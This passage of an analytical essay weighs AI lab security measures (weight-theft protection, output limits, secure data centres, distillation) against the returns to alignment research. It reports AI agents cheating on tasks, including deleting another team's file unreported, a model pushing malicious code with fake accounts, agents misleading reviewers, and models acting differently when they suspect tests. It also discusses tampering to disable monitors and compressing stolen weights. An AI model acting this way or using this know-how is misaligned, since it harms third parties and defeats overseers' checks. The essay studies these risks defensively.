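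Braun thinks tampering may be much easier than theft. At SL5, a lab would tightly restrict what leaves the isolated network that holds its models, which would make it hard to steal weights that run to terabytes. It couldn't restrict what comes in nearly as much, because training requires large amounts of outside data. To tamper with a model, an attacker would need to get only something small inside, as in the attack on Natanz.

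The steps an attacker would need to take then depend on the model. If the model would turn against its developers given the chance, they need other systems to watch and restrain it, and an attacker could disable those. If the model is well aligned, Braun expects it to have fewer restraints around it, so the attacker could undo the alignment of a single copy and let it act. He thinks this would be easier for a capable attacker than stealing the weights. He expects attackers to be less interested in tampering than in theft, but thinks people who worry about AI escaping human control should be more concerned about tampering.

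Tampering may be harder than this suggests. A thief only has to get the file out, but someone who tampers with a model has to get the change past the lab's tests and keep it hidden afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne note that sabotage tends to show up as poor performance, and that comparing a model with saved earlier versions can reveal crude changes to its weights. Outsiders who plant misleading material in public training data can't control whether the lab uses it or what the model learns from it. A state might also hesitate to release an AI that nobody controls, because the state would be in danger too, but that gives it little reason to avoid subversion that would leave it in control of the AI.

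Braun's point about numbers may not hold for attackers who plant material on the public internet for a model to train on. They never have to enter the lab, so raising its security from SL3 to SL5 doesn't necessarily reduce the number of parties who can try this. Checking the training data and testing the finished model are better defences. Tampering with the later stages of training usually does require inside access, so ordinary security helps there. Two-person approval for code changes, reliable logs and checks on staff make both tampering and theft harder, while an output limit protects only against theft.

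The likely attackers also differ between tampering and theft. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with a model, and insiders and terrorists moderately likely, though terrorists would probably manage only crude attacks. They leave criminal gangs off their main list because tampering is less profitable than theft or ransom. Keeping out criminals therefore does less to prevent tampering than to prevent misuse of stolen weights.

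Suppose tampering accounts for a fifth of all the harm a lab's attackers could do. Stopping every theft would then remove only 80 per cent of that harm, and with the race shares, the step from SL4 to SL5 would remove 68 per cent instead of 85. That step would still bring a jump in protection, but the top level of protection against theft would no longer be enough to make the lab safe.

A lab can also recover from tampering in a way it can't recover from theft. Once it finds the change, it can withdraw the model and go back to a clean version, so the damage depends heavily on how long discovery takes. In a fictional attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a company takes nine months to discover that its coding model is adding flaws on behalf of Chinese intelligence, and every system updated in that time is suspect. If the company had found out after three months, there would have been far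 less software to replace.

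## Protecting the weights alone, and what still leaks

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a lab should focus on protecting its weights, which might be possible even if it can't protect everything from the strongest states. Security doomers, as he uses the term, think that nobody can keep AI systems safe from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He partly agrees with them, because he suspects that protecting most of a company's research ideas would be too burdensome, since an employee can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two.

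Brundage thinks weights are easier to protect because they are huge and hardly anyone needs to read them. A trillion-parameter model takes up a few terabytes, and he says even a company's own researchers rarely need direct access to the file. Many of their current tools do give them full access, so his claim is more convincing about what researchers need than about how they work today. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, also stresses size, since nobody can memorise terabytes or recite them.

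If Brundage is right, a company could protect its model weights at SL5 long before it protected anything else at that level. This would be easier than the full SL5 list suggests, but also less valuable, because rivals could still steal ideas and imitate the model.

### How long a copy takes

The cheapest way to use the weights' size as a defense is an output limit, which Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* described in 2024. Stealing the weights takes at least as long as the file size divided by the speed at which data can leave. Copying ten terabytes (80 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 10 gigabits per second, but about 90 days at 10 megabits per second, which is slower than most home broadband.

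| Speed of the outgoing link | Time to copy 10 terabytes | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 2.5 years | 93 days |

The limit on outgoing data works the same way whether the thief got in with a stolen password, an unknown software flaw or a bribed administrator. Rinberg points out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) that even an attacker with full control of the chips can't send data faster than the wire allows.

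But slowing a theft down only helps if something interrupts it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a thief who needs T days finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. If the copy takes 93 days, a 5 per cent daily chance of detection leaves the thief with less than a 1 per cent chance of success. A 1 per cent daily chance leaves 39 per cent, and the 0.1 per cent that the paper assumes leaves 91 per cent. A slow link with poor monitoring therefore does little to stop a patient thief. Good monitoring with a fast link isn't much better, because the alarm may come after the file has gone.

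Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, unlike part of an email archive, which a thief can still read. If so, a lab that cuts the connection when the thief has 90 per cent of the model file may still prevent most of the damage.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Dean's security forecast accompanies, describes how such a theft might go. In the scenario's February 2027, Chinese spies steal the model Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company. They use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers and extract the encryption keys. They then copy about 4 per cent of the 3-terabyte model from each server. The data centre can send about 100 gigabytes per second, so the thieves keep each server below 1 gigabyte per second to avoid an obvious spike in traffic. The active part of the operation takes less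 than two hours. An AI agent monitoring the network detects an unusual transfer, but the weights still get out.

OpenBrain responds by closing many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres. Its next model is about 10 terabytes, so a similar theft would take more than three months. The scenario calls this "3-month SL4" and assumes it slows research only a little. It doesn't treat the measure as a guarantee against a billion-dollar OC5 operation.

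This is a forecast told as a story, so it can't show that the measure works. The arithmetic is sound, since moving 10 terabytes in three months takes a speed of about 10 megabits per second. Dean defines the security levels by whether a lab can resist a theft in under two months, so a limit that stretches copying to three months meets that standard against anyone who has to use the network, even a thief who controls every server. But the margin is thin, because a thief who could halve the size of the file would finish in about 46 days.

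Anthropic has had a real limit on outgoing bandwidth since at least May 2025, when *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary" controls of this kind. Anthropic intended them, like its other protections, to guard against non-state attackers, a more modest aim than OpenBrain's.

### What weakens an output limit

A company can't limit outgoing data to less than it needs to send its customers. Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte. On those figures, a thief who took over the whole outgoing connection could copy the model in one day. A commenter on the post put both the daily text from one data centre and the size of a model at 1 to 10 terabytes, which leaves the ratio about the same.

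Another commenter asked whether somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Surely somebody would, so a thief who wants to stay hidden has to leave most of the bandwidth for normal traffic. Using a tenth of the connection would stretch the theft to 10 days, and using a hundredth would stretch it to 100. The theft takes one day only if the thief doesn't care about getting caught, and it still succeeds if the lab takes more than a day to react.

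Compressing the legitimate text lets a company tighten the limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to do this, and Rinberg's post converts the results into days. Compressing answers with a language model would turn one day into about five, or about ten if that model were adapted to the subject of the text. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible might give 20, but the test used only maths and coding problems, and the method changes the wording that the customer sees.

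Their most extreme method sends only ten bits per answer. A small model outside the secure area drafts an answer, then checks it by sending ten yes-or-no questions to the large model inside. Depending on the test, this corrected 7 to 72 per cent of the answers that the small model got wrong and the large one could get right. Much of the improvement on the easier tests came from the small model rechecking its own work, so the method isn't ready for general use. Rinberg imagines a company placing its strongest model behind the tightest limit, with weaker models relaying its answers outwards. A model that serves only the company's own staff might also need far less outgoing traffic than a public one, if its AI agents work inside the same boundary.

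Thieves can also compress a model, and can go further than its owner would. Companies normally stop at the point where the model still runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on about 0.01 per cent as much text as its developer had used. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. The same compression would cut the 93-day theft to about a week.

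Their results for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, were much worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at 1.5 bits per parameter, though they retrained it on only a twentieth as much text as the small one. They also found signs that bigger models compress better, but for the largest model they measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not the model's abilities. A leading model with trillions of parameters might not survive a 16-fold or 100-fold reduction, but a lab that relies on a three-month limit can't rule out that it would.

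The kind of product a company sells matters as well. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who controls 200,000 accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of the output they receive. Their assumptions, for a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, give these times:

| What the average user receives each day | Full-size model | Model compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
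| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |

A company that sends out a lot of speech and images therefore gives a thief much more outgoing data in which to hide stolen weights. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model physically separate from those that send the finished images and audio, so that only the language model's text has to leave the protected servers. They also tried to make models harder to compress, but this raised the cost to the thief by only 3 to 10 per cent. A hidden watermark in the weights worked better. It can record where and when a copy was made, and it survived ordinary retraining in their tests, but it helps only after a stolen copy is found.

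A thief may not need to steal all of a model's weights. If a company has adapted a freely available model, the only secret part may be an add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes. Rinberg calculates that a 100-megabyte add-on could be sent out in 2.4 hours over a link that carries one gigabyte a day. A state that has already stolen one version of a model might also need only the changes in the next version, if they are small enough to compress well.

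Finally, an output limit does not stop people from physically carrying data out. A 10-terabyte hard drive fits in a coat pocket, and someone who takes an hour to carry one out has moved data at about 22 gigabits per second. Brundage's plan therefore adds armed guards, chips designed to resist physical theft, and a rule that nobody may go near the chips unless several people know exactly what that person is doing. Several parties would also have to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre, because companies need to move models between sites, and a thief who can disguise a theft as an approved transfer avoids the limit altogether.

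### A data centre built around the weights

In August 2026, RAND proposed secure inference data centres, whose protections would go much further than a slow cable. These facilities would be used only for inference, which means running a trained model. They aim for SL5, a security level for which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to set out detailed requirements.

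Because the design keeps the parts of the system separate, an attacker who breaks into the part that receives questions doesn't automatically reach the weights. The one-way links are data diodes, which can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. An attacker can send malicious input through an incoming diode but can't get data back through it. Answers still have to leave by some path, and stolen data could leave the same way.

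Engineers would also formally verify the protocols that govern communication between the parts, which means proving mathematically that they follow their specification. This can rule out whole classes of software flaws, but not mistakes in the specification or attacks that its writers didn't anticipate. RAND tries to keep verification manageable by giving the facility as few functions as possible, all purpose-built.

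Securing the facility would make it less flexible, because it would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial deployments. A government analyst could use a model there to study intelligence reports, but the facility would be much less suitable for a customer whose AI agent browses the web all day, and a poor place to develop the next model.

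RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its confidence rests on engineering arguments, and the design hasn't yet faced a real attack. The design also leaves out the research environment, where a company would want to use a model that speeds up AI research. An output limit can help there at modest cost, but nobody has shown that a narrow measure can bring that environment up to SL5.

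### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Even if a company keeps its weights safe from every state, a rival could still learn how the company built them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights broadly, including new model designs, ways of cleaning data, and methods of training a finished model further or running it more cheaply. These insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so a company can't lock them all in one place.

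Some of the most valuable insights are simple enough to leak in conversation. An engineer could give away the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that most current language models use, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how hard it is to steal. A complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, but a company can't count on its best ideas being complicated.

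Dean compares stealing 1 kilobyte of secrets a month with stealing 2 terabytes of weights. He puts the difference at about a million times, but his figures imply about two billion. At 10 megabits per second, sending a kilobyte takes less than a thousandth of a second, so no workable output limit would stop it.

Of the 44 attack routes in the study, six are new and specific to insights. Outsiders or insiders can watch and listen to staff, read a screen over someone's shoulder, draw information out of an employee in conversation, or get it from a former employee. An attacker can also poison training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The 20 experts who took part worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal things by accident. They thought several routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, were open even to amateurs.

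The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same attackers as the levels for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and the protections for weights at the same level.

| Level | Examples of what it adds for insights |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important devices and networks |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
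| ISL3 | Formal compartments for secrets, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Isolated networks and buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work on secrets, living quarters on site |

The upper levels would disrupt researchers' work far more than a slow cable would. At ISL5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth the burden. Those with cybersecurity backgrounds were more doubtful about soundproofing and shielding than those with intelligence backgrounds. A company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, which is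 close to what Brundage proposes.

The damage from that choice depends on what a rival can do with the ideas. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which cut it to roughly a third each year. A rival whose methods are a year behind would therefore gain about as much from stealing the lab's methods as from tripling its own chips. Stolen methods can also improve every model the rival trains afterwards, whereas a stolen model gradually becomes obsolete.

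Unlike a thief with the weights, a rival that learns a lab's method still has to train a model, which takes chips, data, skilled engineers and time. It might also have discovered the same method by itself a few months later. In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's weights even though its spies have probably kept up with the company's secrets for years. Russian spies in the scenario also steal secrets routinely, but they gain little because Russia has no major AI project to use them in. Brundage similarly argues that ideas matter only once somebody runs them on computing hardware, which governments can control more easily than ideas.

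### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation doesn't require a break-in. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. Moonshot AI allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

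The companies get around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", and teams of developers share premium subscriptions. If a provider blocks one path, their software automatically switches to another. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

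An output limit barely affects this. If the answers in those 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, at two bytes per token, they would total about 32 gigabytes, or about 3 per cent of the text that Rinberg estimates OpenAI sends out in a day. The agencies instead recommend watching for suspicious accounts, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. Altering answers could also harm honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects.

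Brundage replies that a distilled copy isn't as good as the original, so some attackers will still want the real weights. He wrote in 2025 that even if DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. Brown and colleagues also note that models distilled through queries typically fall well short of the model they copy.

More recent figures partly support his view. Just Security puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Open models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones, which would be expected if distillation copies common, visible skills better than general ability. The same gap would also appear if developers tuned their models to public tests.

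These figures don't isolate the effect of distillation, because the lag also reflects the Chinese companies' own research and their shortage of chips. Without distillation, it might have been a year or more. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign helped. The advisory says that distillers reach the frontier much sooner and at lower cost, but some of its details are puzzling. It lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which first came out months earlier. It may be referring to later versions of R1 and V3. The lag shows that distillation hasn't made the copies equal to the originals, but they may still have gained a lot from it.

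A rival also can't distil a model that it can't query. If a company keeps its best model in-house, ordinary customers can't distil it, though an employee or contractor could still do so by misusing their access. Distillation therefore weakens the case for protecting released models at SL5 much more than the case for protecting in-house ones.

### How much of the jump remains

In the earlier sum of harms, using the shares for someone who mainly fears a race, SL4 removed 15 per cent of the harm and SL5 removed the other 85. That assumed a top state gets nothing without the weights. Suppose instead that it gets part of their value from stolen ideas and distillation, and that the harm it does falls only in proportion to the value it still lacks.

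| Share of the weights' value that leaks anyway | Harm removed at SL4 | Harm removed at SL5 | Added by the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 100% | 85% |
| 20% | 15% | 83% | 68% |
| 50% | 15% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 15% | 32% | 17% |
| 90% | 15% | 23.5% | 8.5% |

With these shares, the step from SL3 to SL4 removes 10 per cent, so the last step remains the largest until a state can get almost nine tenths of the weights' value in other ways. With the misuse shares, the last two steps each removed 30 per cent, so any leak to top states makes the last step smaller than the one before it. If half the value leaked, the last step would remove only 15 per cent, and there would no longer be a threshold at the top.

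These figures assume that only top states benefit from the leaks, but weaker attackers can also distil models, and some can steal ideas. If leaks reduced the benefit of every level by the same proportion, SL5 would still account for 85 per cent of the harm that protecting the weights can prevent, but the total would be smaller. A state that can get most of what it wants from fake accounts and engineers who talk also has less reason to spend a billion dollars stealing the weights, so SL4 is more likely to be enough.

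The same result holds in the race example from the previous section. There, the company could spare nine months for safety if its rival never got the weights, because the rival needed 12 months to build a similar AI itself. If stolen ideas cut that time to eight months, the company could spare only five. If they cut it to three months, the company could spare none, even with the weights perfectly protected.

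The jump at SL5 is probably modest for a model that anyone can query, since rivals can start distilling it the day it is released and comparable free models tend to follow within months. The jump could still be large for an in-house model that greatly speeds up AI research. Rivals can't distil that model from outside, and a rival that stole the ideas behind it would still need months of training on chips it may not have.

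## Whether alignment research pays off more smoothly

The case against partial security also depends on the claim that alignment research, unlike security, brings some benefit with every advance. That benefit could be fewer harmful actions by today's models, or a lower chance that a far more capable model escapes human control. Researchers can measure harmful actions by testing existing models, but they have to estimate the chance of losing control of a future model mostly by argument. Advances in alignment might not reduce that chance until they pass some threshold.

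### Measured gains in current models

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares 20 models on 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary it should respect, or reaches the goal in a way that defeats the task's purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

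| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best model would cheat about 8 times in 1,000 such tasks, and the worst about 628. If each case of cheating does similar damage, the harm falls in proportion to the cheating rate. The team with the shared files benefits from a more honest agent even if nobody ever learns to control a superintelligent one. But the tracker compares finished models, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to alignment research.

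An experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is more direct evidence about the research itself. They set AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in data. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, see the score and try again. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

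share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 per cent honest answers has closed half the gap.

For all ten failures, the best score so far rose steadily over many attempts. By definition it could never fall, but it could have stayed flat for a day and then jumped. The leading methods also helped on a test the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

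Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit covering all ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

The shape of such curves depends partly on how researchers combine the results. Chen and colleagues wanted to push the agents towards broad improvements, so they combined several tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on another therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average is one third. Someone using the model would still benefit from the improvements on the first two tests.

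Progress on one failure can also make another worse, so gains don't always add up. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports an AISI warning that cheating could do more harm as models improve, even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. If the rate falls from 4 to 2 per cent while the damage per case triples, total harm rises by half. The research still helped, because total harm would have tripled without the improvement.

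It is less clear whether these gains also lower the risk from far more capable models. The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) gives one reason to think they might. Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). That is a good reason to prevent cheating, but a model that has stopped cheating on small tasks may still be unsafe with large ones.

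### The argument from one critical try

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known argument for a threshold. His *AGI Ruin* argues that developers can train and correct a model only while they can survive its mistakes, and that what the model learns must then carry over to conditions in which a mistake could kill everyone. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but not from a mistake that no one survives.

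Yudkowsky expects the training to carry over badly. Some problems may not appear in weaker systems, and others may return after an initial fix. His main example is a model that behaves well to deceive its developers. A careful developer also cannot just wait, because Yudkowsky expects about five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group. A theft that forces the developer to race would leave even less time.

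He describes a very steep threshold in the returns to alignment research. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the risk of extinction below near certainty. He thinks a developer who managed that could probably get the risk under 5 per cent "with only slightly more effort".

Having only one try doesn't produce this shape by itself. A surgeon may get one chance at a difficult operation, but practice that raises the chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent is worth as much to the patient as practice that raises it from 80 to 90. The threshold comes from Yudkowsky's further claim that developers must get "a bunch of key stuff right" at once, without anyone to tell them what belongs on the list. If r_i is the chance that problem i turns out well, and the problems are independent,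 then

P(success) = Π r_i

As with attack routes, solving most of the problems may then bring little benefit until somebody solves the rest.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, disputes this structure in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He points out that there may be several ways to succeed, any one of which could be enough. If approach j works with probability h_j, the chance of success is 1 − Π(1 − h_j). The table shows both structures with invented figures. In the middle column, each of four problems has a 50 per cent chance of being harmless if left unsolved. In the last column, each of four approaches has a 50 per cent chance of working.

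| Problems solved, or approaches developed | Success if all four problems matter | Success if one approach is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0% |
| 1 | 13% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 94% |

The first piece of work adds about 6 percentage points in one case and 50 in the other. So whether alignment has a threshold depends largely on which case is closer to the truth. Approaches that all rely on the same mistaken assumption would fail together, just as layers of security do if one insider can bypass them all.

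### Learning before the critical try

Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he argues that they can learn a good deal beforehand. Researchers can build small models that show particular failures, and they can test methods for understanding how models work inside. He worries more that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

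He also rejects one drastic leap from safe to dangerous intelligence. Developers can keep training a model as its abilities gradually increase, so each version differs only a little from one they have already studied. If he is right, what they learn from one version should mostly apply to the next. The discussion around *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises a possibility between the two views, in which progress is gradual until AI can do research by itself and then jumps to superintelligence. Developers would then have to stop just before the jump to use what they had learned.

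Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance, and that everyone dies if they fail to solve it, but if they succeed they can study the problems it would have hidden. This is a good answer to the claim that the later problems are hopeless, but there is still a threshold, because work on those problems may bring no benefit until somebody solves deception.

His earlier essay *Corrigibility* (2017) offers a more general reason for optimism. A corrigible AI, as he uses the term, helps people notice and correct its mistakes and keeps them informed and in control. It doesn't need to know exactly what its overseer wants, because even with a rough idea it can predict that the overseer would want that idea to be more accurate. It therefore helps improve itself and builds successors that are also open to correction. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine,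 where a small misstep doesn't matter, rather than along a balance beam.

Christiano's argument makes the threshold easier to reach but doesn't remove it. A model that is too far from corrigible won't help anyone correct it. Once a model is close enough, extra precision matters less because the model helps to fix what is left. Christiano also warns that an AI which accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's goals could turn against the overseer if their goals differ slightly, and that corrigibility learned in training might fail in unfamiliar situations. Developers would struggle to tell whether a model was corrigible enough, because its motive for accepting correction is hard to measure.

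Even Christiano believes many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers choose problems they can solve. Researchers could therefore publish results steadily while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe.

### When a model suspects a test

Measured improvement can also mislead if models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. UK AISI investigated this after an incident in July 2026, during a hacking exercise in which it had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43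 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

AISI researchers then replayed the situation in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). A model on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. They also asked it separately whether attacking would do harm.

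With about four additions, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also had a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would hurt real people. A test made up only of questions would have missed most of this behavior.

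The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment, which generally makes models hold back. More recent Anthropic models suspect this more often. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

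A simple calculation shows why the explanation matters. Suppose a model attacks at rate r when it suspects nothing and never attacks when it suspects a test, which it does in a share a of runs. Then

measured attack rate = (1 − a) × r

If r stays at 40 per cent while a rises from 10 to 90 per cent over several versions, the measured rate falls from 36 to 4 per cent. This looks like steady progress, but the model is as dangerous as before whenever it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects a test just as often in real use, its behaviour there improves too, but that improvement disappears if it learns to tell tests from real work.

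Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. In four other incidents, Anthropic found that Claude's instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says that its environment isn't real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspects a test.

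Newer models don't always score better on alignment tests. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

This problem may affect the smoother results too. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents developers from training on them but doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models more aware of being tested, which is a useful precaution but only covers awareness they could detect.

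Alignment research could even do more harm than good if it gives developers false confidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing research with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company that wrongly believes it has solved alignment may release a model it might otherwise have held back. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this danger by choosing failures that existing tests can measure. They acknowledge that unknown or rare failures have no such tests, and that serious failures may appear only during work lasting several days.

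### Who looks for the gaps

A state that wants a company's weights looks for gaps from the start, while a model's ordinary faults mostly show up by accident. If a model has ten such faults, each spoiling one task in 1,000, fixing five cuts the number of spoiled tasks from ten per 1,000 to five. In the earlier example of ten attack routes, closing five lowered the chance of theft by only three percentage points.

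Christiano notes that AI systems try to cause trouble only if people have already failed at significant parts of alignment. Alignment research can therefore prevent its adversary from existing, while a security team can at best persuade a hostile state to choose another target. This is the strongest reason to expect alignment research to pay off more smoothly than security, at least while models have no hidden goals.

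But a model may search for gaps simply to finish a task, and fixing a few does little if it keeps looking for others. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project while trying to complete an exercise. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed. In most of those cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer.

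People, too, search for gaps in a model's refusals of dangerous requests, which alignment research tries to make reliable. Anyone who wants help with a weapon can keep rephrasing the request. Gray Swan puts the chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse at 2.9 per cent per attempt. At that rate, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 77 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so training models to refuse resembles defending weights against a persistent thief.

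### Comparing equally hard cases

The supposed contrast sets the hardest security problem against the easiest alignment problem. The table separates the two.

| | Easier case | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Criminals and ordinary state operations, where each improvement stops some thefts | A top state determined to get the weights, where one open route may be enough |
| Alignment | Accidental faults in current models, where each fix prevents some harm | A far more capable model that hides its goals, where one unsolved problem may be enough |

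Security work and alignment research both bring gradual benefits in the easier cases, and both may have thresholds in the hardest ones. Someone who worries about top states stealing weights but expects AI to fail mainly through ordinary, visible mistakes can expect alignment research to bring more gradual benefits than security. Yudkowsky's picture doesn't support preferring alignment research on these grounds, because it implies that most alignment research also brings little benefit until it is good enough. The benefits of alignment research are more gradual in Christiano's picture, but this depends on developers noticing failures while they can still correct them.

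Even in the hardest case, a company that discovers a hidden goal before the model can act on it can retrain the model or stop using it, whereas a company that discovers a theft can't get the copy back. But as with a billion-dollar theft, nobody can fully rehearse a loss of control, because a test that gave a possibly misaligned model a real chance to take control would itself be the critical try.

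## What the shape of returns implies for spending

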